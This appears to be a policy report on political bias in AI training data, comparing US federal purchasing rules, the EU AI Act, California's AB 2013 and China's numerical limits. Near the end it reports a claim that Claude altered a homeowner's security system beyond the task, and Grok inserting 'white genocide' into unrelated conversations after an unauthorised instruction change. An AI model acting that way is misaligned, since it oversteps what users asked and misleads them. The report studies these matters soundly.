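*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, recommends that AI systems be accurate about facts and neutral between lawful opinions about values. For a dataset, this would mean removing false claims but keeping every lawful opinion, including unpopular ones. "Lawful" gives curators a clearer boundary than "reasonable" because they can look up the law.

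However, the law differs between countries and changes over time. Some countries ban Holocaust denial, for example, while the United States does not. In a country that bans criticism of its government, a dataset limited to lawful opinions would reproduce the censorship. Even where the law protects free speech, Rozado's rule does not specify how much text to include for each lawful opinion, so a curator would still need one of the balance targets.

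Measuring neutrality between lawful opinions is also difficult. Rozado combined four measures: how closely a model's wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, the leaning of its policy proposals, its tone when discussing 290 public figures, and its answers to political questionnaires. Conversational models leaned left on all four. But Rozado acknowledges that some Democratic phrases, such as "gun violence", may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". A model that wrote like an ordinary person could appear to lean left on the first measure.

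Rozado also sees dangers in both uniform and varied systems. If most models share a leaning, opinion in society may become less varied, and people who distrust that leaning may distrust AI altogether. If models differ, people may choose the ones that agree with them. This second risk counts against Fisher and colleagues' suggestion to rely on a market of differently biased systems.

### Documenting the imbalance instead

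Ceron and colleagues do not recommend equal shares to correct the left-leaning majority they found. They argue that giving all opinions an equal chance could violate constitutions or human rights, for instance by including defences of Nazism. They would rather have developers document what the data contains, so that others can trace a model's behaviour back to it.

The Nazi example is a good argument against giving equal space to every opinion that exists. It is a weaker argument against giving equal space to two mainstream positions on a traffic charge, because a curator can balance those without including Nazis. But the curator still has to decide which positions are mainstream, a decision that documentation avoids.

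Documentation would describe a dataset without changing its text. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would list a system's leanings on economic, social and other questions, along with likely sources of bias, including the training data and the make-up of the teams that built and tested the system. Because leanings can vary by place and language, each country and language would need its own label.

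Such a label still depends on political judgements, such as which policies count as left-wing. Fisher and colleagues leave open whether governments, companies or users should decide what goes on the label.

A label for the traffic example could show the 750 documents for and 250 against, next to the opinions of residents and specialists. Readers could then compare the data with whichever target they prefer. The model would still have been trained on three times as many documents in favour as against, and a warning might not protect its users. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias.

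## What do governments require of training data?

Governments have started to write binding rules on training data, but few of these rules specify what the data must contain. American government purchasing rules mainly concern a model's answers, and a California law requires only disclosure. The European Union has adopted a requirement that data for some systems be representative, but has postponed it. China sets numerical limits on what the data may contain.

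| Rule | What it governs | How developers show compliance | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal purchasing | Answers and disclosure | Documents for the buyer, government tests | In force |
| EU, high-risk systems | Data | Technical documentation and an assessment before sale | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Disclosure | Public summary of training content | In force, with extra time for older models |
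| China, public services | Data and answers | Sampling tests and registration | In force |
| California | Disclosure | Documentation on the developer's website | In force since January 2026, challenged in court |

### What the American order means by "neutral"

President Donald Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), issued in July, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and rules out answers slanted towards an ideological dogma. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements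 or can readily find out about them.

The word "intentionally" in the neutrality principle affects how it applies to training data. The audits described earlier found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in ordinary web crawls. A developer who trains on such a crawl has not obviously encoded anything on purpose, whereas one who reweights it has made a deliberate choice. On this reading, the principle restricts developers less if they leave an inherited imbalance in place than if they try to correct it.

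The principle is also partly a disclosure rule, because it exempts judgements that users can find out about. Vendors can meet that part by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so a model with a leaning could qualify if its vendor is open about the leaning.

The order's only example of a dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or DEI, which it defines to include concepts such as systemic racism and "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which matches the complaints about Gemini. Read broadly, "manipulation" could also cover a developer who balances the number of men and women in pictures of engineers. The order applies only to language models, but it lets agencies extend the principles to other kinds of model.

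### What vendors must reveal

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is the guidance the order called for. It sets two levels of disclosure. At the lower level, agencies must request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, user instructions, a way to report biased answers, and a "card" that summarises the model, the system or the data. Few vendors produce all three kinds of card, and the guidance does not require a data card, so a vendor can probably meet the minimum while revealing little about its corpus.

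Agencies can request more where they need more assurance, for instance for a chatbot that serves the public. Several of the suggested questions concern training:

- what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects factual accuracy;
- which kinds of output the safety filters block;
- how the vendor tested for bias, and with what results;
- whether any training took place abroad, and in which country;
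- what the developer changed to comply with another government's rules.

None of these questions covers what share of the documents leans left or right, or what share any group wrote. Because of the last question, a developer that adjusted its data to satisfy European discrimination law might have to report the adjustment to an American buyer, who could regard it as ideological.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance does not bind national security systems, and it expires on 11 December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

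### The contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, turned the principles into contract language that it later softened. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's comparison, the March 2026 draft repeated the reference to DEI. The June draft dropped it but still required contractors to develop models according to the principles. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies then raised objections, including to the principles (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

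The final version of the GSA's AI acquisition policy took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to put accuracy and objectivity first. That wording applies to training data, but it requires effort rather than a particular result.

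The government may run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. Because it can add factors, a vendor cannot be sure in advance which model would pass. The government may also suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any significant change that makes a model's answers materially more biased.

A US federal contract clause creates an incentive to publish training data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a "fully open model" must have public training, validation and testing datasets as well as public code and parameters. Contractors need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to the suppliers of such models, but this exemption does not cover open-weight models with secret data. The incentive favours corpora that outsiders can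 check, though it has nothing to do with balance.

A contractor that loses a contract for breaking the clause may have to pay the cost of removing the model, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. By early December the clause had been in effect for less than seven weeks, so there had been little time to enforce it. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking, which could change the wording again.

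### Europe's standard of representativeness

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the data itself. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or mark exams. Their training data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Its statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used, and developers must account for the place and setting of use. They must also check for and act against biases in the data that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

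This requirement resembles a balance target based on public shares, except that the relevant public is the people the system will evaluate. A tool that screens nurses in Portugal would need data that represents applicants for nursing jobs there, not internet users in general. The law sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". A developer would show compliance by documenting where the data came from, how it was prepared and what gaps remain. For most of these uses, the developer assesses its own compliance.

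Article 10 does not determine the mix of opinions in an ordinary chatbot's training data, because it applies to high-risk systems and a general chatbot is not normally one. Systems intended to influence how people vote are on the high-risk list, but a chatbot that only answers questions about rent control is not intended to do that.

No one has had to comply with the high-risk rules yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade federation for the leasing industry. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, had already argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk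 systems, and considers the changes more cosmetic than real, which would leave developers with more time to meet much the same demands.

### Two laws that require only disclosure

The Act treats general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, differently. Article 53 requires their developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main public and licensed datasets, the use of customers' data and synthetic text, and the websites that supplied the most content. Large developers must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken.

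The template allows very broad answers about quantity. A text corpus can be listed as under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion, and the middle band spans a factor of 10,000. A list of domains is more informative, but it would not reveal most of the Chinese government text that Waight and colleagues traced, which was mainly on other kinds of site. The summary also omits any measure of political leaning.

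New models have had to meet this requirement since August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can penalize developers for a missing summary, but the law gives it no grounds to penalize them for an accurate summary of unbalanced training data.

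California's law, known as AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative systems released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets that covers 12 points, including the data's sources or owners, the number and types of data points, any cleaning, and whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text. None of the 12 points is about the representation of groups or opinions. The law has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through general consumer protection law.

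xAI sued to block the law at the end of December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The vagueness argument has some force, because nobody knows how high a "high-level summary" may be. But a summary that vague also gives away few secrets, which weakens the first argument.

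The federal government may also oppose such laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order meant to protect developers from a costly patchwork of state laws. That order told officials to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally compel disclosure and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so AB 2013 stands unless a court or Congress overrides it.

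### China's numerical limits

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful sources and take steps to improve the "truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity" of training data. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values", so the state has already settled some questions on which the data might otherwise include diverse views.

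A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 turned these principles into numbers. It works in stages:

1. Before collecting from a source, the developer samples it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, the developer may not collect from that source.
2. After collection, the developer checks the material again and applies the same 5% limit.
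3. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, and at least 96% must be acceptable. No more than 160 of the 4,000 can fail.
4. Software checks a random sample of at least 10% of the corpus, with a stricter pass rate of at least 98%.

The list of unacceptable content includes incitement to subvert state power, damage to the country's image, violence, pornography and several kinds of discrimination. The document also calls for several sources in each language and a reasonable mix of domestic and foreign sources. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

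The limit on sources can remove far more than the banned content. Suppose a sample of 1,000 articles from an overseas Chinese newspaper contains 60 that unlawfully criticise the party. At 6%, the newspaper fails, and the developer also loses the other 940 articles, including those on cooking and football. A state outlet with no such articles passes, so the procedure would raise state media's share of the training data even without a rule favouring it.

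China allows views on its prohibited list to make up only a small part of training data, however many people hold them. This is a maximum, unlike the "minimum coverage" target in the first section. China's numerical limits don't set proportions for views on other subjects, such as rent control.

The same document also sets requirements for the model's answers. Developers need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and must show that it refuses at least 95% of those sampled. They need another 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those, so it cannot pass by declining to discuss politics.

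In China, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they launch. The regulator had registered 302 generative services by the end of 2024. A developer that fails the tests may be unable to release its product legally, which is a stronger incentive to comply than California's uncertain penalties.

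### Measuring groups without asking about them

To show that its data represents people fairly, a developer has to know characteristics such as their ethnicity and gender. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation makes this difficult because it prohibits, with limited exceptions, processing data that reveals ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. The prohibition does not cover gender, so counting women is legally easier than counting members of an ethnic minority. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that the prohibition extends to facts that can be inferred from other data, so developers cannot avoid it by guessing.

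Guessing people's ethnicity also makes measurements of bias less accurate. Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply for jobs, 1,000 of them from a minority. A screening tool wrongly rejects 20% of the minority applicants and 10% of the others, a gap of 10 points. The developer guesses ethnicity from surnames and labels 1,000 people as minority applicants, but only 600 of them are. The tool wrongly rejects 160 people in the labelled group, or 16%, and 940 of the remaining 9,000, or 10.4%. The measured gap is therefore 5.6 points, just over half the real one.

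The AI Act creates an exception for developers of high-risk systems, who may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and synthetic or anonymous data would not suffice. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. Deletion protects the people concerned, but developers may have to collect the labels again to check the next version of the system. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus extended the legal basis for some of this processing. The Commission had proposed opening it to AI systems and models outside the high-risk category.

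Developers who are permitted to use data on ethnicity may still not have it. A job applicant can state their ethnicity on a form, but most web pages do not record their author's, and the dialect classifier described earlier was often wrong. Labeling text by political opinion can also raise privacy problems. Sorting anonymous documents into left and right reveals little about anyone, but sorting forum posts under real names creates a record of those people's politics. The law makes an exception for opinions that people have clearly made public themselves, which probably covers a newspaper columnist but may not cover everyone in a tenants' forum.

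Post-training is easier because developers can ask their raters for explicit consent, which they cannot get from everyone who wrote billions of web pages. Stray's proposal to favour answers that both sides approve of depends on knowing each rater's position, and a few thousand paid participants can agree to provide it.

### Should a government define neutrality?

A government has an interest in how models describe it, which makes it a poor judge of whether they are neutral. China's limits are an extreme example. The American order is much milder, but it too names only ideas associated with the president's opponents. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the US Supreme Court warned against letting the government change private speech to suit its own idea of balance. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to a chatbot's answers.

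The order presents the government as a customer. It says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Any large customer may set terms, and a developer who dislikes them can decline the contract. An agency that answers citizens' questions about taxes has good reason to want a chatbot that does so without adding political comments.

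American law limits the purchasing argument. In a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS, the Supreme Court held that the government may decide what it funds, but may not use that funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. A vendor can give federal users a different system prompt without changing anyone else's product. Pretraining data is harder to separate, because training a second large model for one customer would be very expensive. The argument is therefore stronger for instructions and settings than for the corpus that every customer shares. The "reasonable efforts" standard in the final GSA clause puts relatively little pressure on the corpus.

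Vice President JD Vance went beyond the customer's argument in a speech on 1 December 2026. *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (webindia123, 2026) quotes him as saying that the creators of almost every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", are extremely secular and progressive. He said that without accountability to the American people, they would embed their worldview in every answer. He also claimed that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. The news aggregator Semblen noted in *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama* that its sources reported this claim without further detail.

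Molloy (2026) replied in the *New Republic* article *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* that Musk, the exception, is "the one guy who's been caught doing it". In May 2025, for example, Musk's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The evidence on training data only partly supports Vance. Developers' politics cannot fully explain the left lean, because it is already present in the web text they collect. But the example answers that the audit examined leaned further left than the web text, and developers choose those answers.

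Vance also called on Congress to protect free speech in the age of AI, and warned that otherwise the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history. The government's rights as a customer could not justify a law governing what every model may answer. Vance's warning supports the case against an official definition of neutrality, since that president would inherit any power to define it.
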